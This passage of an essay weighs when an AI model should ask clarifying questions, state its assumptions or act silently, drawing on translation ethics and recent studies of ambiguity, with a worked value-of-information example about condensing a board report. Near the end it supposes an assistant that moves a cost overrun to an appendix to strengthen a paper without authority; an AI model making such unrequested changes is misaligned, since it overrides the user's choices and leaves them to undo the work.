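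When details were missing, the agents' guesses seem to have come from what the model had learned in training. Fewer of the words in their search queries came from the user's question, and more appeared neither in the question nor in any document the agent had found. The agents also changed direction more often and retrieved more new documents, but they didn't make more use of those documents in later searches. Such guesses can fail the first condition, because a model's habitual assumption is a safe default only if the user shares it.

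### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

Wen and colleagues also found that, for three of the four kinds of altered question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Taken at face value, this suggests that an agent would do better to say nothing about the gap.

The comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because the agents themselves chose when to state one. They were probably more likely to notice large gaps, which lead to worse answers whatever the agent writes about them. Similarly, patients who see a specialist are often sicker than those who see only a family doctor, but that doesn't mean specialists make people ill. Wen and colleagues likewise suggest that when an agent didn't notice anything missing, the gap may have been mild enough for it to infer a plausible reading.

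One of their examples replaced *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms, with "a fungus" in a question about how temperature affects its trapping nets. DR Tulu stated that it would interpret the phrase in two ways, and covered both worm-trapping fungi and structures in the fruiting bodies of a different group. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Omitting the statement would not have helped it identify the species the user meant.

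Researchers could measure the effect of stating assumptions by giving an agent the same underspecified questions and randomly instructing it either to state its assumptions or to leave them out. They would also need to follow the rest of the conversation, because the scores cover only the first answer. A user who reads that the agent considered two kinds of fungus can reply with the right one, but a user who gets a confident answer about the wrong fungus may not realise it needs correcting.

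### Can models recognise a gap when asked?

An assistant that shows no awareness of a gap may have missed it, or may be able to recognise it but answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to tell these cases apart. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and the rest unambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each was ambiguous.

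In the judging test, GPT-4o identified 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4.1 identified 75.5%. When the task was to answer the questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 0.5% of the ambiguous ones and GPT-4.1 on 0.3%. Claude Haiku had the highest rate of any model, at 4.9%. Su and Cardie conclude that models can often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. They suspect that training is responsible, because human raters tend to reward answers that seem helpful. They also suspect that different rewards could teach models to ask.

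But the models may be worse at detecting ambiguity than this suggests. GPT-4o also labelled 62% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 did so for 52%. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will be right about most of the ambiguous ones, even if it is poor at distinguishing them from clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labelling 94% of the unambiguous questions correctly but only 15% of the ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku responded with a request for clarification about as often to clear questions (5.4%) as to ambiguous ones (4.9%), so these requests weren't evidence that it had detected an ambiguity.

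The low rate of clarifying questions doesn't mean the models silently resolved the ambiguity in every other case, because Su and Cardie counted several kinds of response as answers. A response could name one actress without comment, say which film it assumed the user meant, or list the actress in each film. For a short factual question, listing all the answers may be the best response. The prompt also told the models to answer the question, which would have made clarifying questions less likely.

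Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but their clarifying questions even rarer. The share of ambiguous questions on which Claude Haiku asked for clarification fell by half, to 2.4%. Asking less often makes sense if the passage settles what the user meant, but a passage about the 1982 film shows only that an answer exists. An assistant that has just found a good source may be especially likely to overlook that the user might have wanted something else. This would also be consistent with the research agents' well-cited answers, though the agents weren't tested for it.

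When explaining why a question was ambiguous, the models mentioned confusion between people or things with the same name more often than human annotators did, and unclear scope much less often. Scope was also the detail the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study most often left out. If the pattern holds more widely, models are least likely to detect the kind of gap users leave most often.

### Results on newer models

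Most of the models that Su and Cardie tested date from 2023 to 2025. They call the two Claude models version 3.5 in the text but list them as version 4.5 in an appendix table. Either way, the tested models are several generations behind the best models of late 2026, and GPT-4o's behavior may not be a good guide to GPT-6's.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, tested somewhat newer models on questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. The posters often relied on the picture to explain what they meant. One asked, "How do I remove this?", above a photograph of a metal fitting. The researchers took 653 such questions and wrote a second version of each that included the missing details, in this case that the fitting was left over from a white hook on the ceiling. They call this "explicitation", a term translators also use, which they may have borrowed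 or come up with independently.

Rewriting the questions to spell out the details raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and more than doubled that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Larger models seem better at working out what a user means, but even they did noticeably better when they didn't have to. Letting GPT-5 search the web helped with the original questions, but less than rewriting them did, because the model has to know what "this" refers to before it can search for anything useful.

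Part of the gain probably comes from the facts that the rewritten questions add, rather than from clearer intentions. One user posted a picture of three baby dragons and asked whether there were any more. The rewritten question names the video game they come from, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who sets the task. The user knew which game it was, but a model that couldn't recognise it from the picture lacked information about games as well as about the user. The researchers also excluded questions that earlier models answered well, so the remaining ones are harder than what people typically ask.

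The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4, which asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases when Wen and colleagues had removed every detail they could. It asked far more often than the two smaller research agents, which did so at most 2% of the time, and the older models in Su and Cardie's study. Still, more than half of GPT-5.4's answers showed no sign that it had noticed a gap. The tasks were too different to show a trend, and none of the studies tested a GPT-6 model.

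### Gaps in software and in code

Silent defaults cause a different problem for developers who build products on a language model. A developer might write a prompt asking for summaries of customer complaints without saying to leave out customers' names, because the model has always left them out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met 41.1% of such unstated requirements. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20%.

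A default can be widely shared and still be unreliable if it depends on a model that the developer will later replace, whereas a human translator who has learned a client's preferences usually remembers them. Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't fully solve this problem. Yang and colleagues found that models have trouble following long lists of requirements, some of which may conflict. Developers do better to specify the most important requirements and let the model fill in the rest.

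For coding agents, which edit and run programs for a user, one wrong assumption can also affect everything they write afterwards. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called Ambig-SWE by removing details from descriptions of real software problems. The agents struggled to tell the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones. An agent that can't do this can't apply any of the three conditions for silence, because it doesn't know that it is making a choice. The agents performed up to 74% better when they interacted with a simulated user who had the missing details than when they worked alone.

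## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

The simulated user in the Ambig-SWE test had every missing detail and no other work to interrupt. A real user has to stop, read the question, remember the task and write a reply. If the user is in a meeting, the work may be delayed two hours for a one-word answer. An assistant that never asks will sometimes do the wrong job, but asking about everything leaves the user doing much of the work.

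Translators face the same choice when a client's text is unclear and the deadline is close. Pym approaches it by treating translation as risk management, an idea he developed in a 2015 article and a short book published in 2025.

### Four things to do with a risk

Pym's *Risk Management in Translation* defines risk as the probability that the whole act of communication will fail. Even a translation without mistakes fails if it arrives too late or its readers don't trust it.

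One of Pym's examples is an Australian message telling residents that a bushfire is approaching and that it is too late to leave. A translator might worry about the word "you", since many languages have formal and informal versions and Japanese would more naturally leave it out. But the fire is moving fast, and a clumsy pronoun is unlikely to stop anyone from understanding the message. Pym suggests that a translator might reasonably accept that small risk and use machine translation to get the message out quickly.

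Pym's *Cooperation, risk, trust* (2021) describes four ways of handling a risk, using the example of a Spanish text that mentions "the last war". The translator suspects that English readers won't know which war this is. The column on the board report extends Pym's scheme to assistants.

| Strategy | The translator | The assistant asked to "cut this down for the board" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Writes "the Spanish Civil War", being very sure that this is correct | Finds last quarter's board paper and follows its format |
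| Transfer the risk | Asks the client, or writes "the last war" and leaves readers to work it out | Asks the user which version the board needs |
| Take the risk | Writes "the Spanish Civil War" without being sure | Shortens every section without comment |
| Trade one risk for another | Writes "the last war" and adds a footnote suggesting which war it was | Shortens every section and adds a note about the other possible version |

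A translator should have a reason for taking a risk. If the text refers to the same war several more times, readers who miss the first reference may misunderstand the rest, so a probable guess could be better than a vague phrase.

In his 2025 reply to his critics, Pym says the greatest risk translators face is losing their credibility, because nobody can benefit from a translation they don't trust. He thinks translators should generally spend more effort where more is at stake, but a mistake in an unimportant place can still give people reason to doubt the rest. For example, if the board paper misspells the chair's name, the directors may wonder about the figures.

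An assistant can lose a user's trust by guessing wrong and delivering the wrong paper, but also by asking trivial questions, such as whether to write "12%" or "12 per cent".

Daniel Gile, a conference interpreter and researcher, argues that risk more often limits translators' decisions than drives them, and that their aims better explain their behaviour (Gile 2021). He adds that translators don't always work harder where a failure would do more harm. Pym accepts that translators have other aims, and describes the rule about effort as a lesson for students, not a law of behaviour. It is unclear whether the lesson helps. Pym reports a 2023 master's thesis in which learning the theory didn't make a small group of students translate better, though he thinks a before-and-after design might have given a different result.

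### Who carries the risk after a question

Pym counts checking a doubtful point with the client as a transfer of risk. Suppose the assistant asks about the board paper and the user replies, "Just the decisions." If the board wanted a summary of everything, the mistake is mostly the user's. The assistant still bears the risk of leaving out a decision or describing one wrongly.

Translators can also transfer risk to protect themselves. Pym says that translating literally is often a way to tell the client, "Don't blame me; I put what was in the text!" During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and his colleagues studied official health information in Melbourne and found that most translations were extremely literal. This moved the risk of failure to the people who wrote the English texts, but many residents found the technical language confusing. Community associations then simplified the messages and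 put them into other formats.

Transferring a risk is therefore useful only if the person who receives it can do something about it. A user who knows what the board expects can clear up an unclear request in seconds, but a reader who sees "the last war" and knows little about Spain can only guess which war is meant. An assistant that asks a question mainly to avoid blame protects itself without necessarily helping the user.

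### What professionals are expected to ask

ISO 17100, the main international standard for translation agencies, sets requirements for a service that meets the client's specifications (ISO, 2015). A translator who doesn't understand a specification can't be sure of meeting it, so someone has to be available to explain it. Gouadec advises translators to check doubtful points with their project manager or client. A project manager may already know the answer, or can combine several translators' questions into one message.

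In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, a post on the American Translators Association's website, the translator Claire Cox (2017) favours asking the client, but suggests first trying to solve the problem alone and then discussing it with a colleague. She warns that the terms translators feel they have worked out by instinct are often the ones that cause trouble. If the client doesn't reply, she advises repeating the concern when delivering the text.

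Some translators object to asking at all, as the title of a 2021 forum discussion, *NEVER ask the client*, suggests. One contributor proposes a useful compromise, asking for context but not for linguistic advice, and gives the example of a magazine article stating that "Arabic poetry is big". The author might have meant that it is varied, great or difficult, and nothing else in the article showed which. The translator therefore has reason to ask which meaning was intended, but should already know how to express it in the target language.

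The same division applies to assistants, which can choose between a table and a list themselves but can't know whether the board has to approve anything at the meeting.

Interpreters in court have less time to investigate, and a guess can become evidence. Under NAJIT's code of ethics, interpreters who haven't heard or understood a speaker should seek clarification instead of guessing. They also have to be careful about how they ask. In a review of *Risk Management in Translation*, Gu objects to Pym's description of informal side conversations between interpreters and defendants in a Spanish courtroom as practical problem-solving. Gu, who works as an interpreter in Australia, writes that these conversations would raise serious concerns in the courts there, where interpreters have to be impartial and open about what they do.

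An assistant that interprets between a patient and a doctor should not privately clarify what the patient says. Suppose the patient reports taking "a few" tablets. If the assistant privately asks how many and then tells the doctor "four", the doctor will think the patient volunteered an exact number. The doctor might have learned from "a few" that the patient wasn't counting. The assistant should translate "a few" and let the doctor ask, or tell both of them that it is asking.

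### Calculating the value of a question

Professional advice indicates what kind of thing to ask about, but not whether a particular question is worth the interruption. Decision theorists have a way to work this out. The American engineer Ronald Howard described the value of information in 1966, and M R and colleagues apply the idea to assistants. In words, the value of a question is the expected result of the best response after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best response now. In symbols:

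V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is a possible response, and *U(y)* is how useful it would be to the user. "E" means an average over the unknowns, weighted by probability, and "max" means choosing the best response. The formula compares choosing a response after getting the user's answer (the first half) with choosing one without it (the second half). It leaves out the drawbacks of asking, so a question is worthwhile only if its value outweighs them.

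A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline the user prefers would not, even though the answer would reveal something about the user. How much an assistant learns from an answer can therefore be a misleading measure of the question's value.

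### The board report in numbers

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the whole report condensed and a 30% chance that the user wants only the decisions. The right version has a value of 1. The wrong version has a value of 0.4, because the user will notice the problem before the meeting and ask for the other version, but will have lost some time. These numbers are invented.

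If the assistant acts now, it should condense the whole report, since that is the likelier reading. The expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, it will produce the right version, with a value of 1. Asking therefore adds 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, and the assistant should ask if the burden of asking is smaller than that.

Suppose the right version saves the user an hour of work. A question is then worth asking if it takes no more than about 11 minutes of the user's time, including any delay. Most people at their desks can answer "Everything, or just the decisions?" much faster than that.

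Now suppose the assistant has permission to email the finished paper to the directors, so the user would discover a mistake only after they had received the paper. If that outcome has a value of −2, acting now is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. The question is then worth 0.9, or 54 minutes, so it would be reckless not to ask.

The assistant could also condense the report and tell the user in a note which reading it chose. A user who sees the note can ask for the other version straight away, so suppose a wrong guess is now worth 0.8. Acting now is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so a question would add only 0.06, or less than four minutes.

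| What happens after a wrong guess | Value of the wrong version | Value of acting now | Asking pays if it costs less than | Confidence above which a question costing 0.05 isn't worth asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices it later and asks for the other version | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 92% |
| A note lets the user correct it at once | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 75% |
| The directors have already received it | −2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 98% |

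The last column shows how sure the assistant must be of its reading before a three-minute question is no longer worthwhile. It comes from a simple rule for two readings, in which the value of asking is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the difference between a right and a wrong result.

The figure of 0.8 depends on the user reading the note. If the user reads it only half the time, a wrong guess is worth 0.6 on average and a question is worth 0.12, twice as much as before. An assistant that states its assumption at the bottom of a long message shouldn't count on the full 0.8.

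The assistant can also lower the stakes by leaving the user to check the paper and email it to the directors, which reduces the value of asking from 0.90 to 0.18.

Pym would probably be wary of this arithmetic. He writes that translators don't have numbers flashing in their minds, and that they sense from experience where a text might go wrong. An assistant can't measure the probability of the first reading as exactly 0.7 either. But many decisions don't need such precision. If the directors might receive the wrong paper, an assistant should ask a clarifying question even if it is 95% sure of its reading rather than 60%. The exact probability matters mainly when little is at stake, and then a wrong decision about whether to ask does little harm.

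The formula also doesn't specify whose benefit to count. M R and colleagues count only the user's, whereas Pym wants everyone involved in a translation to gain something from it. In the board example, directors who approve a payment based on an incomplete paper may lose more than the user does. An assistant that also considered the directors would ask somewhat more often.

### Training an assistant to ask better questions

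To apply the formula, an assistant has to predict which missing details matter most. M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for image-generation requests. They needed to know exactly what each request left out, so they started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details. The researchers hid between one and fifteen of these, favoring important ones, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request.

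Another model played the user. It was given the whole description but told to answer only what the assistant asked. After the conversation, the assistant wrote its own description of the image, and a third model checked how many of the hidden details it contained. The assistant's reward during training was the share of those details it had recovered. The table gives the results on 78 new photographs with a patient simulated user that answered every question.

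| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question for each hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

When the assistant asked no questions, training made almost no difference, so it hadn't simply become better at guessing what people put in pictures. The untrained model gained surprisingly little from asking. It could have recovered everything with perfect questions, but it wasted most of the questions it asked.

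The trained assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose, it asked roughly two fewer questions on average than the fixed number, and recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower across the trained versions and simulated users. One likely reason is that it had always practised with a set number of questions, so it had no experience judging whether another was worthwhile.

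The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to fifteen. Each person did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one. On average, people answered 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one, yet the trained model's images were closer to the photographs. Rounds with the trained model were also shorter, taking about seven and a half minutes instead of nine.

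The trained model asked fewer questions, but its conversations were longer, averaging 267 words compared with 195 for the untrained model. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Developers who measured the burden on users only by counting questions would miss this extra length. The researchers didn't ask participants how tiring they found the conversations or whether they preferred the images.

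The study also provides little evidence about when an assistant should ask, because both models kept asking until the participant stopped them. Participants could look at the photograph at any time, so they always had a correct answer available. But a user who wants a board paper has no finished copy to consult, and may not have decided what it should contain.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

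Huang and colleagues use a method called CLEAT to measure the value of asking a question. During training, they run the same task several times from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The difference in the average result is the value of that question. They also train a separate program to predict this value. When the agent is in use, the program prompts it to ask only if the predicted value is above zero.

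Unlike the general formula, this method accounts for whether the agent can use the answer. The formula calculates what a question is worth to an assistant that always makes the best choice afterwards. But if a user replies "Just the decisions" and the assistant condenses every section anyway, the question was worthless to the user. Huang and colleagues train the agent alongside the program that predicts the value of questions, and they keep updating the predictions as the agent improves. When they stopped updating the predictions, their results were worse in all six settings they checked.

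With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, 13.2 percentage points above the best alternative, and 84.0% on judging whether an instruction left out something important, a gain of 6.5 points. Some of the other gains were under one point and smaller than the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance.

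Even so, many requests remained unclear. In one test of questions with missing information, CLEAT's agent obtained every necessary detail in only 34.9% of cases. It answered correctly in 48.4%, so it sometimes succeeded without all the details.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that needs no training. The model writes down several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then predicts how the user would answer a possible question and how much that answer would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange, and otherwise acts at once.

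One test involved cooking for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that asked at every opportunity by about six percentage points. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with a small fraction of the questions.

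In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared an assistant whose first answer was final with one that the user could correct. REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, because acting and waiting for a correction was often just as good. In a comparison using one small model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections combined. This fits the board example, where a note that makes mistakes easy to correct reduces the value of asking.

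Giving an ordinary model more time to think didn't have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than considering whether it had understood the question. These results don't support the idea that a model that thinks for longer will be more careful about what the user meant.

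### Tired users and users who don't know

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how many others the assistant has asked. A user may happily answer a question about the board paper, answer the fourth in a single word, and reply "whatever you think" to the seventh. By then the user is irritated and the answers are less useful. An assistant with several doubts should therefore ask about the most important one first, and can settle minor points itself.

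M R and colleagues tried to prepare their assistant for this by training one version with simulated users who might stop answering at any time. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones, and scored slightly lower. This may be because the simulated users stopped at random, whereas the researchers suspect that real people stop when they feel they have explained enough.

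Sometimes the person who receives the question can't answer it. An executive's secretary may have forwarded the request about the board report without knowing what the directors want. Translators often have this problem because the client didn't write the text. In the board example, if there is only a 50% chance that the user knows the answer, the question is worth 0.09 instead of 0.18. It may also take more time, since a conscientious secretary could spend half an hour trying to find out. The assistant can reduce this effort by making the question easy to decline, for example by adding that it will condense the whole report unless it hears otherwise.

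A wrong answer to a clarifying question can be worse than no answer. A user who feels obliged to reply may pick an option at random, and the assistant will then treat that guess as an instruction. Asking is supposed to transfer the risk of a misreading to the user, but here it only hides the risk, because the assistant no longer has a reason to mention the other reading when it delivers the work.

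### How far to trust simulated users

Simulated users tend to make questions look more useful than they are, because they know exactly what they want, reply immediately and never resent being asked. The evidence for CLEAT and REVOIR comes entirely from such users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared one of their simulated users with human annotators, who agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That makes the simulated user's preferences more credible, but it doesn't show how a busy person would react to being asked.

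The experiment by M R and colleagues is the best evidence that better questions also help real people, but it covers only copying pictures. The models in these studies are much smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may ask better questions without special training or may need to ask fewer.

### Readings the assistant didn't think of

An assistant can calculate the value of a question using only the readings it has thought of. If it believes that "cut this down" can only mean condensing every section, it will put the chance of being wrong at zero. Asking then appears to have no value, so the assistant will go ahead however much harm a mistake would do.

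This could be a common problem, since the research agents Wen and colleagues tested usually showed no sign of noticing that something was missing from a question. REVOIR has the same problem. For the factual questions, its model listed five guesses about what the user meant, and if the right one isn't on the list, no question about it will seem worthwhile. Overconfidence has a similar but weaker effect. If an assistant is 95% sure of a reading that is right only 70% of the time, it will value a question about the board paper at 0.03 instead of 0.18, and may not ask.

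When a mistake would have serious consequences, an assistant could therefore look for another reading of the request as a separate step before deciding whether to ask. It could imagine a sensible person typing the same words but wanting something else. None of these studies tested this step on its own, but REVOIR does something similar when it lists its guesses.

The form of the question matters too. "Do you want everything condensed, or just the decisions?" is quick to answer, but it covers only the two readings the assistant already has in mind. "What will the board do with this?" takes longer to answer but can reveal a reading the assistant missed. The user might reply that the chair will read it aloud at the start of the meeting, in which case neither version would have been suitable.

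## What must an assistant disclose about the reading it chose?

An assistant that goes ahead without asking still has to decide how much to tell the user about the reading it chose. Translation scholars reached this question through an argument about money. In 1996 Pym complained that skopos theory produced "mercenary experts" who could "fight under the flag of any purpose able to pay them". If the client sets the purpose, and the purpose justifies whatever the translator does, a client could pay to have a cautious report turned into a sales pitch.

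Nord accepted that people could read the skopos rule as a version of "the end justifies the means". She thought that might be tolerable in a general theory, but translators work for particular people in particular cultures, and their work can hurt those people. Her remedy, first proposed in 1989, was loyalty, which she defined as the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the reader as people.

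### Loyalty and fidelity

Fidelity is a relationship between two texts, which anyone who knows both languages can check by comparing them, while loyalty is a relationship between people who, in Nord's words, "expect not to be betrayed". A translator can achieve one without the other. Translating Paul's word "porneia" as "Unzucht" throughout a German New Testament matches the Greek consistently, but "Unzucht" is an obsolete legal term for sexual practices that the law punished. Nord thinks German readers will assume that Paul is warning other people about things that they, the readers, would never do. Paul wanted his readers to change how they lived, so the faithful translation undermines his purpose and misinforms German readers.

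Loyalty requires a translator to foresee where a translation will clash with somebody's expectations and to explain any clash that can't be avoided. It doesn't require doing what everybody wants, which may be impossible when author, client and reader want different things.

In *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions* (1991), Nord argues that readers' expectations of a translation come from the conventions of their own culture. Some expect the author's exact opinions, others the form of the original, and others just a readable text. According to Nord, a translator who breaks those conventions without telling readers "what he is doing, and why" deceives them. This is a strong claim, because every sentence of the translation might be defensible on its own. Readers go wrong when they draw conclusions about the original that the translation no longer supports.

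The same thing can happen with the board report. If the user expects a summary of the whole report and the assistant returns only the decisions, the user may conclude that the report contained little else of importance, even though nothing in the short version is false.

Nord's claim also implies that a translator who does what readers expect has nothing to explain. If that carries over to assistants, how much to disclose depends on what the user expects, not on how hard the choice was. An assistant that deliberated at length about a table would have nothing to disclose if it did what the user assumed it would. But it would need to disclose that it had dropped an appendix if the omission would confuse the user, even if the decision took little thought.

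### A New Testament that takes sides

In 1999 Nord and her husband, the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger, published a German translation of the New Testament and other early Christian writings. Many Bible translators work in teams drawn from several denominations, and Nord observes that these teams often have to compromise on wording that doesn't take sides. She and Berger instead chose one clear interpretation wherever they could, because they were writing for lay readers who couldn't judge between two. They held that loyalty permits this only if the translator discloses the decision and justifies it, for example in a footnote.

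One of the passages is John 1:5, where a light shines in the darkness and, in the King James Bible, "the darkness comprehended it not". The Greek allows a gloomy reading, that the world failed to recognise Jesus, and a confident one, that the darkness was powerless against the light. Berger and Nord translated the line as saying that the darkness did not swallow the light.

Nord gives two reasons for this. Biblical authors tend to write more concretely than modern readers are used to, which favours a physical struggle over a failure of understanding. She also argues that an author who wants to persuade people wouldn't begin by telling them that the effort is hopeless. The second argument looks weaker. The author was evidently willing to mention failure early on, since the King James version has "the world knew him not" only five verses later. Readers who know Nord's reasoning can look up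 that verse and disagree with her, but they would have nothing to check if they were told only that the translators preferred "swallow". This is why Nord's condition requires translators to justify their choice as well as admit it.

The New English Bible, which a joint committee of British Protestant churches began publishing in 1961, has "the darkness has never mastered it". One can master an enemy or master a subject, so the English verb keeps both meanings, whether or not the committee chose it for that reason. Wording like this needs no footnote and doesn't require any denomination to give way. But lay readers may not notice that there are two meanings, and will take whichever one occurs to them. Nord thinks lay interpretations of controversial passages have done a lot of harm to believers and to the Church.

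Assistants often write for lay readers too. Suppose a tenant asks who pays for a broken window, and the lease makes the tenant liable for "windows and doors damaged by misuse". It isn't clear whether "damaged by misuse" applies to both or only to the doors. Repeating the clause would be faithful but wouldn't help a tenant who has read it and not understood it. The assistant can say that the phrase probably covers both, because it would be odd to treat windows more harshly than doors, but that the landlord might read it differently.

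Berger and Nord marked some of their choices in the text but not others. In the Letter of James, a passage on desire, sin and death struck many scholars as a string of unconnected remarks. The translators added linking phrases, such as one comparing the process to "a twofold procreation", and left them unmarked because they thought the first readers would have seen the connection. When they wrote of God's "new" creation, they put "new" in square brackets. They explained their general approach in a 22-page preface.

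Berger and Nord's judgement about what needed marking is questionable. Where the Brazilian version that Nord prints for comparison has "Do not be deceived, my beloved brothers", they warn readers not to fool themselves about "this terrible sequence of events". Their translation omits the brothers and leaves "terrible" unbracketed. Nord describes the linking phrases as guidance for the reader, not additions to the message, but "terrible" looks like a comment on it. Translators who have settled on an interpretation can easily mistake words that express it for neutral ones. An assistant that judges its own choices is probably prone to the same mistake.

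### Is a choice acceptable once it is announced?

In the traditional wording of Mark 2:28, the Son of Man is "Lord even of the Sabbath". Berger and Nord wrote that he has the right to interpret the Sabbath in favour of humans, because they believe that being "lord" of a law meant, in the Greek of the time, having authority to interpret it. Their translation received hostile reviews. A theologian complained in a German newspaper that a translator who doesn't translate literally presumes to be "master of the word" instead of its servant. Another reviewer objected to modern expressions such as "sex scandal" and called the approach "completely idiotic".

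Nord replied that the preface had announced the translation's purpose, and that critics could judge only whether the translation achieved it. Her reply is open to Pym's objection to purposes that translators set for themselves, since a translator could escape criticism by announcing any purpose, including serving whoever pays.

Readers who are told that a translation modernises its source aren't deceived, and they can buy another one. But announcing a purpose doesn't show that it was a good one. Under Nord's principle of loyalty, translators also must not turn the author's intentions into their opposite. If she and Berger had made Paul recommend adultery, no preface could have excused it. Critics can therefore ask whether a stated purpose respects the author, though they may not get a firm answer, because nobody can ask Paul, and what he intended is partly Berger's reconstruction.

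A preface can also leave out information readers would like to have. Berger had argued in his 1967 doctoral thesis that Jesus interpreted the Jewish law and did not abolish it. Nord reports that Berger was accused of heresy for this. He may well have been right about Mark 2:28, but he had defended that view for three decades, and a reader might reasonably consider that when weighing the translation.

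Disclosure lets a user check how an assistant used its discretion, but doesn't give the assistant any more of it. This limit is easier to apply with assistants because the user can usually reply. Suppose a user asks only for a shorter version of a paper, and the assistant writes, "I moved the cost overrun to an appendix so that the paper makes a stronger case." Telling the user is much better than moving it silently, but the assistant had no authority to make that change, and the user now has to undo it.

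### What people assume when nobody tells them

The German scholar Juliane House distinguishes between overt and covert translations. Readers of an overt translation can tell that it is a translation. A wartime speech by Churchill, for example, remains a speech to the British even in German. A covert translation reads like an original written for its new readers, as a tourist brochure should. To achieve this, the translator may change a good deal by applying what House calls a "cultural filter".

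A covert translation needn't deceive anybody. Tourists don't care whether a brochure was first written in Spanish. But a covert translation can mislead readers who treat it as evidence of what somebody said. Suppose a company's chairman writes an evasive letter to shareholders, and the translator makes it more direct because German readers prefer directness. The German shareholders may think the chairman has admitted more than he did.

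Gutt's theory helps explain why they would think so. When somebody presents a text as a translation, readers presume that it resembles the original in the respects that matter to them. They seldom spell out which respects those are, and the translator may have others in mind, so both can use the word "translation" in good faith and still misunderstand each other. Gutt doubts that texts like the brochure count as translations, since their readers don't take them as reports of what somebody else wrote.

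An assistant creates a similar presumption when it writes "Here is a summary of the report." If it writes "Here are the decisions the board has to make, taken from the report", the user will expect much less. An accurate label is often all the disclosure a choice requires, and it takes almost no time to read.

The American translator and scholar Lawrence Venuti has a broader complaint about covert translation. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), he argues that English-language reviewers praise translations for reading as though nobody had translated them. He quotes another translator, Norman Shapiro, who compares a good translation to a pane of glass that people notice only when it has scratches or bubbles. Venuti objects mainly on cultural grounds, because fluent English makes foreign books seem less foreign and hides the translator's work. But invisibility also makes errors harder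 to suspect, because a mistranslated sentence can read as smoothly as an accurate one.

Research on machine translation supports this. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a review by Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues of work on how people use machine translation, reports that clumsy wording tends to lower people's trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can mislead them more. Current assistants rarely write clumsily, so one that misreads a request will probably still write smoothly.

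Machine translation can also be covert in a more literal sense, when it happens inside a larger task. Suppose a manager asks what customers are complaining about, and the assistant translates 300 Polish reviews before summarising them. A manager who doesn't know about the translation has no reason to wonder whether a sarcastic "wonderful service" was counted as a compliment. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation aren't professional translators, so most users couldn't check the Polish even if they knew about the translation.

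More information doesn't always help people. Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote text in a language they didn't know. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the text but didn't improve it. A note from an assistant could likewise raise a user's confidence without improving the result. For example, "I have carefully checked this against your report" is reassuring but gives the user nothing to act on.

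### Which duty comes first?

Nord wants translators to be loyal to several people at once, but those people's interests can conflict. Chesterman's *Proposal for a Hieronymic Oath* sets out four models of translation ethics that differ on whom to favour. Under an ethics of representation, the translator's main duty is to represent the source text or its author truthfully. An ethics of service puts the client's requirements first, as skopos theory does. An ethics of communication aims at understanding between people from different cultures. Under a norm-based ethics, translators do what their culture expects of a translation, so that people can trust them.

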